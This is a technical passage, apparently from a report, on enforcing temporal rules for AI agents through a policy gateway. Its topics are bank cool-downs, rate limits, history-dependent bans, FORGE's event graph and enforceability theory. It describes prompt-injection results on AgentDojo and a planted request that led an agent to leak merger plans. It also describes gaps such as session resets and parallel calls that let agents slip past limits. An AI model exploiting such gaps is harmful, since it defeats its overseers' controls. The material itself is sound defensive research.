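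### Cool-downs

A *cool-down* rule requires a pause between two uses of the same tool. AWS's example forbids a transfer if another transfer completed in the last minute:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 1m Action::"transfer"::response{ eventResource: resource }
};
```

The condition here has to match responses, for the same reason as in AWS's one-use approval policy. A condition on `::request` would match the request that the engine is evaluating, so even the first transfer of the session would fail.

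Counting the current call does no harm in a rate limit, because the policy can adjust its threshold. With a limit of three calls, it refuses when the count exceeds 3 rather than when it reaches 3. A cool-down only checks whether a matching event exists, so it cannot distinguish the current call alone from the current call plus an earlier one.

Matching responses brings back the problem with parallel calls. If the agent requests two transfers one second apart and the first takes two seconds, the first is still running when the engine checks the second, so both pass. A safer policy counts requests in the last minute and refuses if there is more than one. It measures the pause from the earlier request, so a second transfer could still begin while the first was running if the first took more than a minute. If that matters, the bank can use both policies, which together require a minute after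 the earlier request and a minute after its completion.

In MFOTL, the cool-down can match requests if its window leaves out the present moment:

transfer(a, d, m) → ¬once(0, 60] ∃d′, m′ transfer(a, d′, m′)

The round bracket excludes events that happened zero seconds ago, including the current one. If timestamps are in whole seconds, it also excludes any other transfer made in the same second, so the timestamps need to be precise enough to give each call a different time.

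### Whether refused attempts count

The bank's refund limit covers refused attempts, but AWS's documents are inconsistent on whether a Dogwood policy that counts `::request` events would include them. According to AWS's guide to writing rules in plain English, it would. AWS's event definitions limit request events to "authorized" requests and classify a denial as an error event, as does its overview of temporal policies.

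The event definitions are the better guide because they describe the data that the policies search. If they are right, the limit counts refunds that the engine permitted, including any that the tool then failed to make, but not refunds that the engine refused. This is uncertain because "authorized" might mean only that a request went through authorization, whatever the outcome. The current request counts before the engine has permitted it, so the engine must treat it as a request event at least until it decides.

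A bank can test whether the engine counts refused calls toward a rate limit. It sets a limit of one call in five minutes and makes a call. It makes a second call four minutes later, which the engine refuses, and a third six minutes after the first. By then the first call is too old to count, so the engine refuses the third call only if it counts the refused second one.

Whether refused attempts count matters most for an agent that keeps retrying. Suppose the limit is three refunds per hour, and the engine permits refunds at 10:00, 10:05 and 10:10 and refuses one at 10:20. If refused attempts do not count, the next refund can go through just after 11:00. If they do count, the agent has to wait until just after 11:05, when only the attempts at 10:10 and 10:20 are less than an hour old. Another attempt at 10:30 would delay this to just after 11:10. An agent that retries more often than every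 20 minutes would never succeed, because there would always be three earlier attempts within the past hour.

If refused requests count toward a cap on money, one mistake can block later transfers. Suppose the agent mistypes an amount and requests a transfer of $20,000 instead of $200. The engine refuses, but the request still puts the account over its $5,000 limit for the next hour, so the engine also refuses the corrected transfer. An attacker who can plant instructions in the agent's input could block a customer's transfers this way. The bank's rule does not specify whether refused transfers count, and this risk is a good reason to exclude them.

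If the refund limit must include refused attempts, an MFOTL formula can count the distinct request identifiers in request *or* error events. This works whichever document is right, and it counts each attempt once even if the attempt produced both kinds of event. Without access to the identifiers, a Dogwood policy could add the numbers of request and error events, but it would count some attempts twice.

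The refusal should also contain the earliest time at which another attempt could succeed. PromptGate returns the number of seconds to wait and which limit the caller has reached. An agent can then tell the customer about the delay instead of prolonging it by retrying too early. Privy's documentation is also inconsistent about whether refused requests count toward the totals. According to one passage, Privy collects their values regardless of the decision. According to another, it updates the totals only after signing, which a refused request never reaches.

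### A new session resets the count

All of Amazon's temporal limits apply within one session. The program that calls the gateway chooses the session identifier, so it can reset every count by choosing a new one. AWS therefore warns that such a limit is "not a security control against a determined caller".

Resets can also happen without bad intent. If the host program starts a session for each chat, a customer who closes the chat and opens another gets three more refund attempts. Joint accounts also raise the effective limit. Each session is tied to both a session identifier and a user identity, so two people who share an account have separate histories even if the host uses the same session identifier for both. Each of them could make three refund attempts in an hour, even though the bank's limit is per account.

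AWS's documents are also inconsistent about requests without a session identifier. According to the overview, such a request fails if the engine has a temporal policy, but in the private-banking walkthrough the gateway generates an identifier. If the gateway generated a new one for each request, every history would be empty and no limit would apply. The host should therefore always send an identifier.

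The host could partly fix this by using the customer's identifier as the session identifier, so that all of a customer's chats share one history. But every temporal policy would then use that shared history, so an identity check in one chat would permit transfers in another, which a bank might not want. Authorizations from the customer's different chats would also have to wait for one another, since the gateway handles one at a time per session. The joint account would still have two histories, one for each customer.

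The limitation comes from how Amazon's service stores events, not from the logic. The service's event definitions let a condition match only events from the current session. A bank that ran its own Dogwood engine could in principle keep one history for each account instead, but it would have to combine the events from all sessions in the right order and protect them itself. AWS has since released a Dogwood Local Engine, according to the AWS Open Source Blog.

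Amazon's gateway has a separate rate-limiting feature that works across sessions. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes limits per user across every tool, model and agent behind the gateway. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* explains that administrators choose how to group the traffic, for instance by fields in a caller's sign-in token. But AWS's *Rate limit metrics* lists only seconds and minutes as periods for request limits, so the feature cannot express a limit of three refunds an hour. Even a limit of one refund a minute would allow sixty an hour. The feature also measures requests, tokens and connections, not the dollars in a transfer.

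Other products keep shared totals outside any single agent's rules. Microsoft's evaluator counts all agents' actions together and can count how many different agents used a tool. Privy lets several policies refer to the same total, measured over a window of 1 to 72 hours. Both can enforce limits that can't be checked from one session's history, though the problem with parallel calls remains.

The bank's payment system is the natural place to keep the transfer total, because it also processes transfers that customers make through the app or with human staff. The host can read the total and supply it to Cedar as `earlier_total`. It has to reserve the amount in the same step, or two sessions could both use the last $2,000 of the limit. The refund limit needs another record, because refused attempts never reach the payment system. The host has to log those attempts itself, by account, in a database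 that all sessions share.

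## Prohibitions that depend on what the agent has already done

At the start of a session, the bank's agent may email anyone. Once it has opened a fraud file, the OUTSIDE-EMAIL RULE forbids emails to addresses outside the bank. This is a *history-dependent prohibition*, in which an earlier action makes a later one forbidden that the policy would otherwise allow. In temporal logic it has the form

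always (B → ¬once A)

A prerequisite rule has the same form as a prohibition, but without the "not". When an event is missing from the record, the engine wrongly refuses a call under a prerequisite rule, which the agent will notice, but wrongly permits one under a prohibition, which perhaps nobody will notice.

Researchers studied such rules long before AI agents, under the name *history-based access control*. Java and .NET used *stack inspection* for security, which bases a piece of code's rights on the functions running at that moment. *Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) calls this approach inherently partial. Stack inspection keeps no record of a function after it returns, so an engine that used it would have no record of the fraud file once `open_fraud_file` returned a number.

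### One flag, and exclusions in both directions

The past-time formula for the OUTSIDE-EMAIL RULE, always (outside_email → ¬once fraud_opened), needs only one stored bit.

In Dogwood, the history goes in the `temporal` block and the recipient in an ordinary Cedar condition:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h Action::"open_fraud_file"::response{
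        eventResource: resource
    }
}
unless {
    context.input has recipient
    && context.input.recipient like "*@bank.example"
};
```

According to AWS, the service records a response event shortly after the call completes. The policy would allow an outside email that the agent requests in that gap. Matching `::request` instead closes the gap, but then a failed attempt to open a file also triggers the ban on outside emails.

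A refusal can also trigger a prohibition. In an AWS example, the agent may not transfer money if the engine denied it a balance lookup in the last three minutes. The policy matches `::error` events, which also record tool failures, so an outage of the balance service would block transfers too.

Some prohibitions have to work in both directions. In the bank's sample trace, the agent filed a dispute about charge C17 at 10:03 and refunded the same charge at 10:09, so the customer might get the money twice. To make the two actions exclude each other, the bank needs two rules:

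```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h Action::"file_dispute"::request{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.charge: context.input.charge
    }
};

forbid (principal, action == Action::"file_dispute", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h Action::"refund"::request{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.charge: context.input.charge
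    }
};
```

Mutual exclusion needs two rules, because with only one the agent could still do both things in the other order. AWS's example matches requests rather than responses. If the rules matched responses, an agent that requested a refund and a dispute at the same moment would get both.

However, matching requests can leave the agent stuck. Suppose the agent requests a refund, which fails because the payment system is down, and then tries to file a dispute, which the engine refuses. AWS's documents are inconsistent on whether refused calls produce request events. If they do, the refused dispute blocks a second attempt at the refund, and the agent can do neither for the next 24 hours.

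### The Chinese Wall

A single flag is not enough when the forbidden actions depend on *which* earlier action the agent took. The classic example is a rule for financial analysts, who must not advise a company if they have inside knowledge of a competitor. In 1989, Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, gave this rule a mathematical form. They group files into one dataset per company, and group the datasets of competing companies into *conflict of interest classes*. A user may open a file only if

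- it belongs to a company whose files the user has already opened, or
- the user has opened no file in that conflict of interest class.

Suppose the system holds data on Bank-A, Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B. A new analyst may open any of it. After opening a file on Oil Company-A, the analyst may still open files on Bank-A but no longer on Oil Company-B. If the analyst had started with Oil Company-B, files on Oil Company-A would be forbidden instead.

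Let ask(s, o) be a request by user s to read file o, and read(s, o) a successful reading. The rule is

ask(s, o) → ∀o′ (once read(s, o′) ∧ class(o′) = class(o) → company(o′) = company(o))

The formula has to refer to past successful reads. If it referred to past requests, a refused request for Oil Company-B would also bar the analyst from Oil Company-A.

Brewer and Nash compared their rule with the Bell-LaPadula model, a military scheme that gives every user fixed clearances. Fixed clearances can keep each analyst on one side of the wall, but someone has to choose the side in advance. If a manager wants one analyst to take over from a sick colleague, the clearances do not show whether that analyst has already read a competitor's files. A stateless policy also cannot distinguish an analyst who has read them from one who has not, for the same reason that it cannot express the VERIFICATION RULE.

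Cedar can enforce the wall if the host program supplies two sets: the companies whose files the user has read, and those companies' conflict classes. The rule allows a request only if the company is in the first set or its class is not in the second. The whole condition appears in the Cedar policy because entries in the sets never expire, whereas the 15-minute limit on identity checks ended up in the host's code.

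Brewer and Nash also warn against treating each combination of a user and a program as a separate user, since one person could then read two competitors' files through two programs. Agents have the same problem if the record starts afresh for every session, because an analyst can then ask about Oil Company-A in one chat and Oil Company-B in the next.

### Separation of duty

*Separation of duty* divides a sensitive task between people so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, a bank may forbid the employee who asks for a refund to approve it. Let asked(p, c) mean that person p asked for a refund of charge c, and approve(p, c) that p now wants to approve it:

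approve(p, c) → ¬once asked(p, c)

The engine has to remember who did what, as a table of people and charges.

Dogwood's `eventPrincipal` field, which identifies who made an earlier request, helps little here because all the events in a session of Amazon's service come from one user. An employee could ask for the refund in one session and approve it in another, and neither session's record would show both steps. The bank would need a record that covers all employees. The record would also have to list the person each agent acts for rather than the agent, or an employee could have one agent ask for the refund and another approve it.

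### Fong's shallow history

For the flag, the analyst's past readings and the table of people and charges, the engine needs a record of which events have happened, but not of their order. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) studies the policies that can be enforced with this information alone.

Fong's monitor stores only the set H of events that it has permitted. When a program requests an action a, the monitor uses only H and a to decide whether to permit it. If it permits the action, it adds a to H. This *shallow history* is enough to enforce the Chinese Wall policy and a rule that classifies programs by their behaviour, under which a program that has opened a network connection counts as a browser and can no longer read the user's files.

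Some policies need more. Suppose a policy allows only the sequences a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c, along with their beginnings.

1. After a, b and after b, a, the monitor has stored the same set, {a, b}.
2. It must permit c in one case and d in the other.
3. Since it cannot tell the cases apart, it permits both c and d in both. It therefore accepts a, b, d, which the policy forbids.

In Fong's classification, a monitor without memory enforces the fewest policies, one with a shallow history enforces more, and one with the full sequence of events enforces the most. If there are finitely many possible events, a shallow-history policy can combine tests of the form "e has happened before" using "and", "or" and "not". It has no equivalent of "since" and cannot nest temporal operators.

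The set does not hold enough information to enforce the APPROVAL RULE. Suppose a supervisor approves charge C20 and the agent refunds $600 of it. The set now contains the approval and the refund. If the supervisor approves C20 again, the set stays the same, although another refund is now acceptable. The set also can't be used to count attempts, because three identical refund attempts leave only one entry.

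Numbering the approvals removes the need to record their order separately. The bank can therefore use either a more expressive policy language or more informative events. Fong points out that, in general, if every event includes its position in the sequence, a shallow history contains as much information as the full one. A comparison of policy languages is fair only if it uses the same events for all of them.

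Fong also considers monitors that can delete entries from the set. Such a monitor could handle unnumbered one-use approvals by deleting the approval when a refund succeeds. But whatever the deletion rule, the monitor cannot enforce some policies, because a set over a few kinds of event has only a few possible values, while the number of event sequences is unlimited.

### "After" and "because of"

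Suppose the agent has opened a fraud file, and the customer then asks it to send the bank's public fee schedule to her accountant. The email uses nothing from the file, but the OUTSIDE-EMAIL RULE forbids it. That is correct if the bank means the rule literally, but if the bank only wants to keep the investigation confidential, the rule blocks more than necessary. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann raised a similar objection to history-based access control for Java and .NET programs. They considered this form of control safe but thought it could block authorised code.

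Brewer and Nash faced the same difficulty. Suppose one analyst can read the files of Oil Company-A and Bank-A, and another can read those of Oil Company-B and Bank-A. If the first copies Oil Company-A's data into Bank-A's files, the second can read it there, although neither has opened a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash prevent this by forbidding users to write to one company's dataset if they can read another company's confidential data. Under this rule, the first analyst cannot write to either company's files, even to correct a typing error.

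A rule about influence requires a record of each event's *provenance*, the earlier events that may have influenced it. In the following example, three agents work for the bank at the same time.

| Time | Event | Direct influence | Influenced by the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | agent 1 opens a fraud file on account 4410 and gets its number | | yes |
| 10:31 | agent 1 tells agent 2 about the investigation | the file number | yes |
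| 10:32 | agent 2 asks to email a merchant | agent 1's message | yes |
| 10:33 | agent 3 asks to email the fee schedule to an accountant | a customer's message | no |

The engine should refuse the email at 10:32 and permit the one at 10:33. If all three agents share one trace, the OUTSIDE-EMAIL RULE refuses both, because both come after the file was opened. If each agent has its own trace, the rule permits both, because neither agent 2 nor agent 3 opened a file.

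### FORGE's event graph

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a policy engine that records influence as well as events. Its *event graph* has a node for each message, tool call and tool result, and an edge from each event to the later events that it may have influenced. The edges come from a *happens-before* relation with three sources:

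- An agent's earlier events come before its later ones.
- A message comes before anything its recipient does after receiving it.
- A tool call comes before its result, and the result comes before anything that uses it.

If one event comes before a second and the second before a third, the first also comes before the third. Two events that aren't connected in this way, like the emails at 10:32 and 10:33, have no order in the graph, regardless of their timestamps.

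Policy writers use Datalog, the database language to which Rego traces its origins. In a simplified form of FORGE's notation, the confidentiality rule is:

```
FromFile(e) :- ToolResult(e, "open_fraud_file").
FromFile(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), FromFile(d).

Deny(a) :- OutsideEmail(a), FromFile(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first line marks the tool's result. The second marks every event that depends on a marked event, so the mark passes to agent 1's message and then to agent 2's request. The last line denies that request. No chain of edges leads from the file to agent 3's request, so the rule does not apply to it.

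In FORGE, as in Cedar, a `Deny` overrides any `Allow`. If the rules produce neither, Cedar denies the request, but FORGE applies the operator's chosen default.

The graph does not help with the fee schedule if a single agent does everything. FORGE cannot determine which parts of a conversation a model used, so it records each of the model's messages as depending on all the messages the model received. Once the file number is in the conversation, every later email is recorded as depending on it, so "because of" means the same as "after". The bank benefits from the graph only if it gives the unrelated work to another agent or starts a fresh conversation.

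### Why chains of influence need recursion

The second line of the policy is recursive, since it uses `FromFile` to define `FromFile`. As with chains of transfers, a rule in first-order logic, and probably in plain MFOTL, can follow only a fixed number of edges. This might be enough within one conversation, because the model's messages depend directly on everything before them. But the chain grows each time one agent passes information to another, so it can exceed any fixed limit.

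MFOTL with the recursive rules of Zingg and colleagues could follow these chains if the trace listed the edges, because each event depends only on earlier ones. Heinzl and Nissl used those rules for two of their intrusion patterns, but they do not prove that plain MFOTL could not express those patterns. They consider it an open question whether realistic attacks require recursion. Rego could follow the chains with `graph.reachable`. The host program can instead copy a label from each event to the next, as the terminal monitor Tether does for files, so that the policy only has to check the label.

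An earlier example comes from Android. An app without permission to send text messages can sometimes get another app to send them. Gunadi and Tiu (2013), in *Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic*, wanted to block this however many apps were in between. Because metric temporal logic cannot express such chains, they added recursive definitions:

trans(x, y) := call(x, y) ∨ ∃z (earlier[n] trans(x, z) ∧ call(z, y))

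Here earlier[n] φ is true if φ was true at an earlier position less than n time units ago. App x reaches y if it calls y directly, or if it recently reached some app z that now calls y. Under one of the paper's policies, which closely resembles the OUTSIDE-EMAIL RULE, an untrusted app that has read the user's contacts may no longer reach the internet, directly or through other apps.

Gunadi and Tiu had no record of which calls influenced which, so they treated a call from A to B and a call from B to C as connected if the two happened close together in time. Cooperating apps could evade this by waiting between calls. On a phone, their monitor took about 10 milliseconds per event for the policies with recursion and 1 millisecond for a policy without it.

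Recursion also makes policies harder to analyze. FORGE always reaches a verdict, in time polynomial in the amount of recorded data. But the equivalence of recursive Datalog programs is undecidable, so FORGE cannot offer the complete policy comparison that Cedar does. Palumbo and colleagues suggest checking for contradictory and redundant rules, but acknowledge that these checks may be incomplete when rules are recursive.

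### Two policies on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while text in the tools' outputs tries to redirect them. Palumbo and colleagues used it to compare two policies, both running in FORGE:

- The *whole-context policy*, from a system called FIDES, refuses any consequential action once the agent's context contains untrusted text. It also refuses to send confidential data to recipients without clearance.
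- The *per-argument policy* checks whether the user asked for this kind of action, and whether values such as the recipient come from the user's request or another trusted source. It can permit an action even if the agent has read untrusted text.

The agent was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Each configuration ran five times on 97 tasks without an attack and 949 tasks with one. In the results below, the agent also saw the user's request again after each batch of tool outputs, which is itself a simple defence.

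| Additional safeguard | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks counted as successful | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Model preselects the tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Whole-context policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Per-argument policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The last two columns differ because AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent attempts the attacker's calls, even if FORGE blocks them. In every attack that took effect under the two policies, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final text. FORGE checks actions but not that text.

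The two policies stopped about the same share of attacks, but the per-argument policy let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks. The whole-context policy refused at least one action in 287 of the 485 runs without an attack, compared with 151 for the per-argument policy. Blocking everything that comes after untrusted text therefore prevented many legitimate tasks, though the per-argument policy also prevented many. A newer model would probably resist more of the attacks by itself, but the policies would refuse the same actions if it made the same calls.

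This gain came from more than provenance. Suppose a user asks the agent to delete the largest file. Every file name the agent might choose comes from a directory listing, so they all have the same provenance. The per-argument policy therefore works out the largest file from the listing and compares it with the agent's choice. It also blocks the deletion if any other listing in the context shows a different largest file. Otherwise the agent could delete the largest file, list the directory again and delete the next largest.

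The per-argument policy would also be wrong for the bank's fraud files, because it treats the user as trusted. If a customer under investigation asked the agent to send an email to her private address, the recipient would pass the check. The email could then disclose what is in her file, because the policy does not compare the email's text with the file.

### FORGE's other case studies

In a smaller test, a document included a request for a GPT-4.1-mini agent to send secret merger plans to an outside address. The agent sent the plans in all five trials despite a written instruction against leaking data. Under a FORGE policy much like the confidentiality rule above, it never sent them, and it completed the legitimate task every time.

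Another test used a group of agents that study the side effects of drugs. An agent may query a US government database only if a supervisor has approved that particular agent in its current session. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none in 15 trials with it, and their answers were correct in every trial. FORGE increased the mean running time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, largely because agents had to ask for approval and try again after a refusal.

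Palumbo and colleagues also encoded the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Enforcing one prohibition in the retail policy requires one flag per order. Once an agent has successfully changed the items in an order, it may not change the order again, not even the delivery address. In three runs without FORGE, agents changed the items and then, in a later turn, the address. All three runs received full scores because the benchmark checks only the final database. Averaged over Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, FORGE raised task success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, though Gemini did slightly worse on airline tasks with FORGE.

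The policy for a programming agent forbids publishing code after an edit until a security scan has passed. The scan must come after the edit in the event graph, so a scan run before the edit does not satisfy the rule.

### Missing edges, time windows and totals

FORGE guarantees that no action that violates the policy will run, provided that every relevant action passes through FORGE and the recorded facts are accurate. A missing edge in the graph can let a forbidden action through, while an unnecessary edge only makes the engine stricter. If agent 1 had put its message in a case note in the bank's database, and agent 2 had read it there, someone would have had to make sure that FORGE recorded the connection.

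FORGE adds some edges by convention. For example, it records a user's message as depending on the last message the user saw, even if the user ignored it. Under the bank's confidentiality rule, if a customer reads a reply influenced by the fraud file, her next message is therefore marked too. FORGE also assumes that it records each event before anything can use it, which may not hold if one function starts several tasks at once.

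FORGE's Datalog has no built-in notion of time. If the host put timestamps in the recorded facts, a rule could compare them, as in Rego, but the policy writer would have to write each comparison by hand. For this reason, Palumbo and colleagues propose adding operators like those of MFOTL.

Totals are easier, because the Datalog engine inside FORGE can compute sums. The policy for the programming agent uses one to block further edits once the unscanned changes exceed 1,000 lines:

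```
TotalUncoveredDiffSize(total) :-
    total = sum size : { UncoveredDiffSize(_, size) }.
```

A successful scan lowers this total, but elapsed time does not. To enforce the bank's limit of $5,000 an hour, the rule would need both the sum and the timestamps.

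## Duties to act later, and what an engine can enforce

Five of the bank's six rules restrict what the agent may do, and an agent breaks them by making a call that the engine should have refused. The sixth, the NOTICE RULE, requires the agent to send the customer a notice within 24 hours after filing a dispute. An agent breaks this rule by failing to make a call, so the engine may have nothing to refuse.

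Let filed(c) be a successful filing that returned case number c, and notified(c) a delivered notice about that case. With times in seconds, the rule in MFOTL is

always ∀c. (filed(c) → eventually[0, 86400] notified(c))

"Eventually" with a window applies to the future in the same way that "once" with a window applies to the past, so this formula is no harder to write than the VERIFICATION RULE, although it is much harder to enforce.

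### Safety and liveness

A property is a *safety property* if every violation occurs by some finite point in the trace and nothing later can repair it. The OUTSIDE-EMAIL RULE is a safety property because once the agent opens a fraud file and then emails somebody outside the bank, it has broken the rule, whatever it does afterward.

A *liveness property* is a property that any finite trace can still be extended to satisfy. The weak NOTICE RULE in LTLf, which has no deadline and no case numbers, is an example:

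always (dispute_filed → eventually notice_delivered)

If a trace contains any number of disputes and no notices, adding one delivered notice at the end makes it satisfy the formula, so no unfinished trace violates it. A finished trace violates the formula if it ends without a notice, but an engine has to make its decisions while the session is still open.

*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) considers the same kind of rule, "every request is eventually followed by a grant", and shows that a monitor can never safely report that it has been violated or satisfied. If the monitor reports a violation after a request, a later grant may prove it wrong, and if it reports success after a grant, a later request may go unanswered.

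Some rules combine both kinds of requirement. The formula "¬transfer until verified" prohibits transfers before the first verification and requires a verification to happen at some point. An early transfer permanently violates the formula, but a verification that hasn't happened yet can still happen later. Without past-time operators, the VERIFICATION RULE needed the extra part "∨ always ¬transfer" to remove the duty to verify customers who never make a transfer.

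### A deadline makes the violation detectable

The 24-hour limit makes the NOTICE RULE a safety property, because once the deadline passes without a notice, no later event can undo the violation. A monitor that looks only at tool calls would not detect the violation until the next call, which might be hours later, so it also needs a clock.

Amara and colleagues prove a condition that shows the effect of the deadline. It applies to metric temporal logic, which has time windows but no variables. If every "until" without a time limit is inside an odd number of negations, a monitor can detect every violation. With d for a filed dispute and n for a notice, the weak rule is

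¬(true until (d ∧ ¬(true until n)))

The formula fails the test because the outer "until" is inside one negation and the inner "until" is inside two. Adding the deadline turns the inner operator into "until[0, 86400]". The outer "until" is then the only one without a time limit, so the formula passes.

An engine may be able to detect a violation that it can't prevent. Suppose the agent files the dispute, and the customer then closes the chat. No more tool calls arrive, so the engine has nothing to refuse before the deadline passes the next morning. If it can only permit or deny calls, it could have prevented the violation only by refusing the call to file the dispute. Refusing every dispute would satisfy the NOTICE RULE, because a bank that files no disputes owes no notices, but it would leave customers without the service.

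The bank could use refusals to put pressure on the agent, for instance by blocking a new dispute while an earlier case still lacks a notice. With file(a, x) for a request to dispute charge x on account a, the rule is

file(a, x) → ¬∃c (¬notified(c) since filed(c))

This depends only on past events, so a deny-only engine can enforce it. But it is a different rule, because it has no effect on an agent that files one dispute and stops.

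A deadline counted in calls would give the engine more control than one counted in seconds, because the engine can block calls but cannot stop time from passing. If the notice had to be among the next five calls after the dispute, the engine could permit four other calls and then refuse everything except the notice. The agent could still stop working at that point, but it could not continue with other tasks until it had notified the customer.

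### Why halting enforces only safety properties

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) characterised the policies that a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a system as it runs. It introduced *security automata*, which examine a program's actions one at a time and halt the program before an action that would violate the policy. An automaton for the OUTSIDE-EMAIL RULE needs two states, "no fraud file yet" and "fraud file opened". The second state has no transition for an outside email, so the automaton halts a program that tries to send one.

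Schneider showed that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Suppose a trace violates the policy. The automaton has to halt the program at some finite point in that trace.
2. At that point, the automaton knows only the events so far. It would therefore halt the program in every trace that begins the same way.
3. If any of those traces complied with the policy, the automaton would have cut off a legitimate run.
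4. So none of them complies, which means that the violation was already settled when the automaton acted.

Schneider's result also requires that a single sequence of actions be enough to determine compliance, as Basin (2012) explains. A rule that the agent must give the same treatment to two customers with identical histories fails this requirement, because an engine would have to compare two sessions to check it.

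Halting an agent can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. The NOTICE RULE with its deadline is a safety property, but halting the agent cannot enforce it because the deadline will still pass. Later work therefore distinguishes events that an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

### Edit automata can hold actions back or add them

A gateway that refuses one call but lets the agent continue does something milder than halting the agent. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies more powerful monitors, called *edit automata*, which can terminate a program, suppress single actions and insert actions of their own.

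These powers make it possible to enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Ray's rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation is a good example:

1. The program attempts a payment. The automaton suppresses it but remembers it.
2. If the program later attempts the confirmation, the automaton inserts the payment and lets the confirmation follow.
3. If the confirmation never comes, the payment never happens either, so nobody has broken the rule.

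This works if the program can continue without the result of the suppressed action, but agents often need a tool call's result to continue. For example, an agent needs a case number to notify the customer, and it gets the number only when `file_dispute` returns. If the engine held the dispute back until the agent requested the notice, the agent would wait for a number that never arrived.

Insertion suits the NOTICE RULE better, because the engine could send the notice itself after a successful filing. Amazon's engine can only allow or refuse a call, so it cannot do this.

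### Which MFOTL rules are enforceable

*Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2022) identifies which MFOTL rules an enforcer can guarantee if it can suppress some events and cause others. In the paper's running example, a system that controls a set of doors, the enforcer can stop a door from opening and can close an open one, but it can only observe knocks.

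A rule is enforceable in this setting if, whatever the system attempts next, the enforcer can keep a compliant trace compliant by suppressing or causing events in the same step. Hublet and colleagues proved that every enforceable property is a safety property. Not every safety property is enforceable, however. "Nobody ever knocks" is a safety property, but the enforcer has no way to stop a knock. Edit automata can enforce some properties that are not safety properties because they can hold an action back and release it later, whereas the enforcer here has to decide what to do about each step when it happens.

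They also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every rule, whether it is enforceable, even when the rules are limited to the form "always φ", where φ depends only on the past and present. But they found a restricted way of writing such rules that covers all the enforceable ones. In this form, the policy writer describes the violation, and every way of committing it must include either an event the enforcer can suppress or the absence of an event the enforcer can cause.

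Every violation of the VERIFICATION RULE includes a transfer request, which the gateway can refuse, so the rule is enforceable. If transfers instead went through a different system and the engine only read that system's log, the formula would be the same, but the engine could not suppress any of the events in it. Whether a bank can enforce a rule therefore depends on where it puts the engine as well as on the logic.

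### Acting just before the deadline

The 2022 enforcer acts only when the system reports an event. It could send a required notice at the next tool call, but by then the notice might be late. Hublet, Lima and colleagues removed this restriction in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024). They distinguish *provisions*, which depend on past and present events, from *obligations*, which depend on future ones. For obligations, their enforcer may also cause actions before any clock tick, even if the system is idle.

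Their example has the same form as the NOTICE RULE. When a user asks a company to delete a piece of data, the European privacy law GDPR requires the company to delete it within 30 days. In one trace, the request comes on day 10 and the system does nothing, so the enforcer has to order the deletion by day 40.

Hublet and colleagues give typing rules that determine which formulas their enforcer accepts. The enforcer can make "eventually[0, b] φ" true if it can cause φ and b is finite. The NOTICE RULE passes if the enforcer can cause notices. Plain "eventually" fails because it sets no deadline for the enforcer to act, but a bank can fix that by choosing one.

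An enforcer is *sound* if every trace it produces complies with the rule, and *transparent* if it leaves compliant traces unchanged. An enforcer that refuses every dispute is sound but not transparent. Hublet and colleagues proved soundness for all the formulas their typing rules accept, and transparency for some of them. In a GDPR case study, their program, WhyEnf, enforced all the monitorable policies in real time with modest overhead.

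At the bank, such an enforcer would have to fill in the arguments of the call. `notify_customer` takes a text, but the formula requires only that some notice go out, so an empty one would satisfy it. The bank should therefore prescribe a standard text. The enforcer also can't guarantee delivery, because the customer's mail server may reject the notice. If the enforcer requests the notice a few hours before the deadline, there is time for another attempt, and the agent still has most of the day to write a better notice itself.

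Hublet and colleagues require the time between clock ticks to exceed the system's processing time plus the enforcer's processing time plus the time for two messages between them, so that the enforcer can keep up. If these were 2 seconds, 0.3 seconds and 0.1 seconds per message, the ticks would have to be more than 2.5 seconds apart. Checking once a minute would be enough for a 24-hour deadline.

### Agent-C checks duties when the session ends

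Agent-C, the solver-based system with the Before predicate, still cannot enforce the full NOTICE RULE because its language has no clock. It can express a duty without a deadline through its After predicate, which requires a later call to a given tool. However, the condition that links the two calls can compare only their arguments. The case number is an output of `file_dispute`, so After cannot require the notice to be about the right case. To link the notice to the dispute, the bank would have to add the charge to the arguments of `notify_customer`, so that both calls contain it.

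When the model replies without a tool call, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and uses the solver to check whether the finished trace satisfies the rules. If it does, the session ends normally. If a duty is still open, the session ends with an error instead of the model's reply. Agent-C does not make the missing call, so the customer still gets no notice. Kamath and colleagues prove their whole-session guarantee only for sessions that end normally.

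The error is still useful because the host program can pass the case to a person. But the session ends normally only if the notice goes out before it closes, which is a stricter requirement than the bank's 24-hour deadline.

### AgentLTL's formulas and prefix checks

Elkoussy and Perez's language, AgentLTL, treats duties differently. It blocks a call that would make the trace permanently violate a rule, and scores everything else after the run.

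Its formulas combine the usual temporal operators with ready-made predicates about calls. These include:

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CalledN(t, n, =) | the agent calls t exactly n times |
| CalledWith(t, a) | some call to t has the arguments a |
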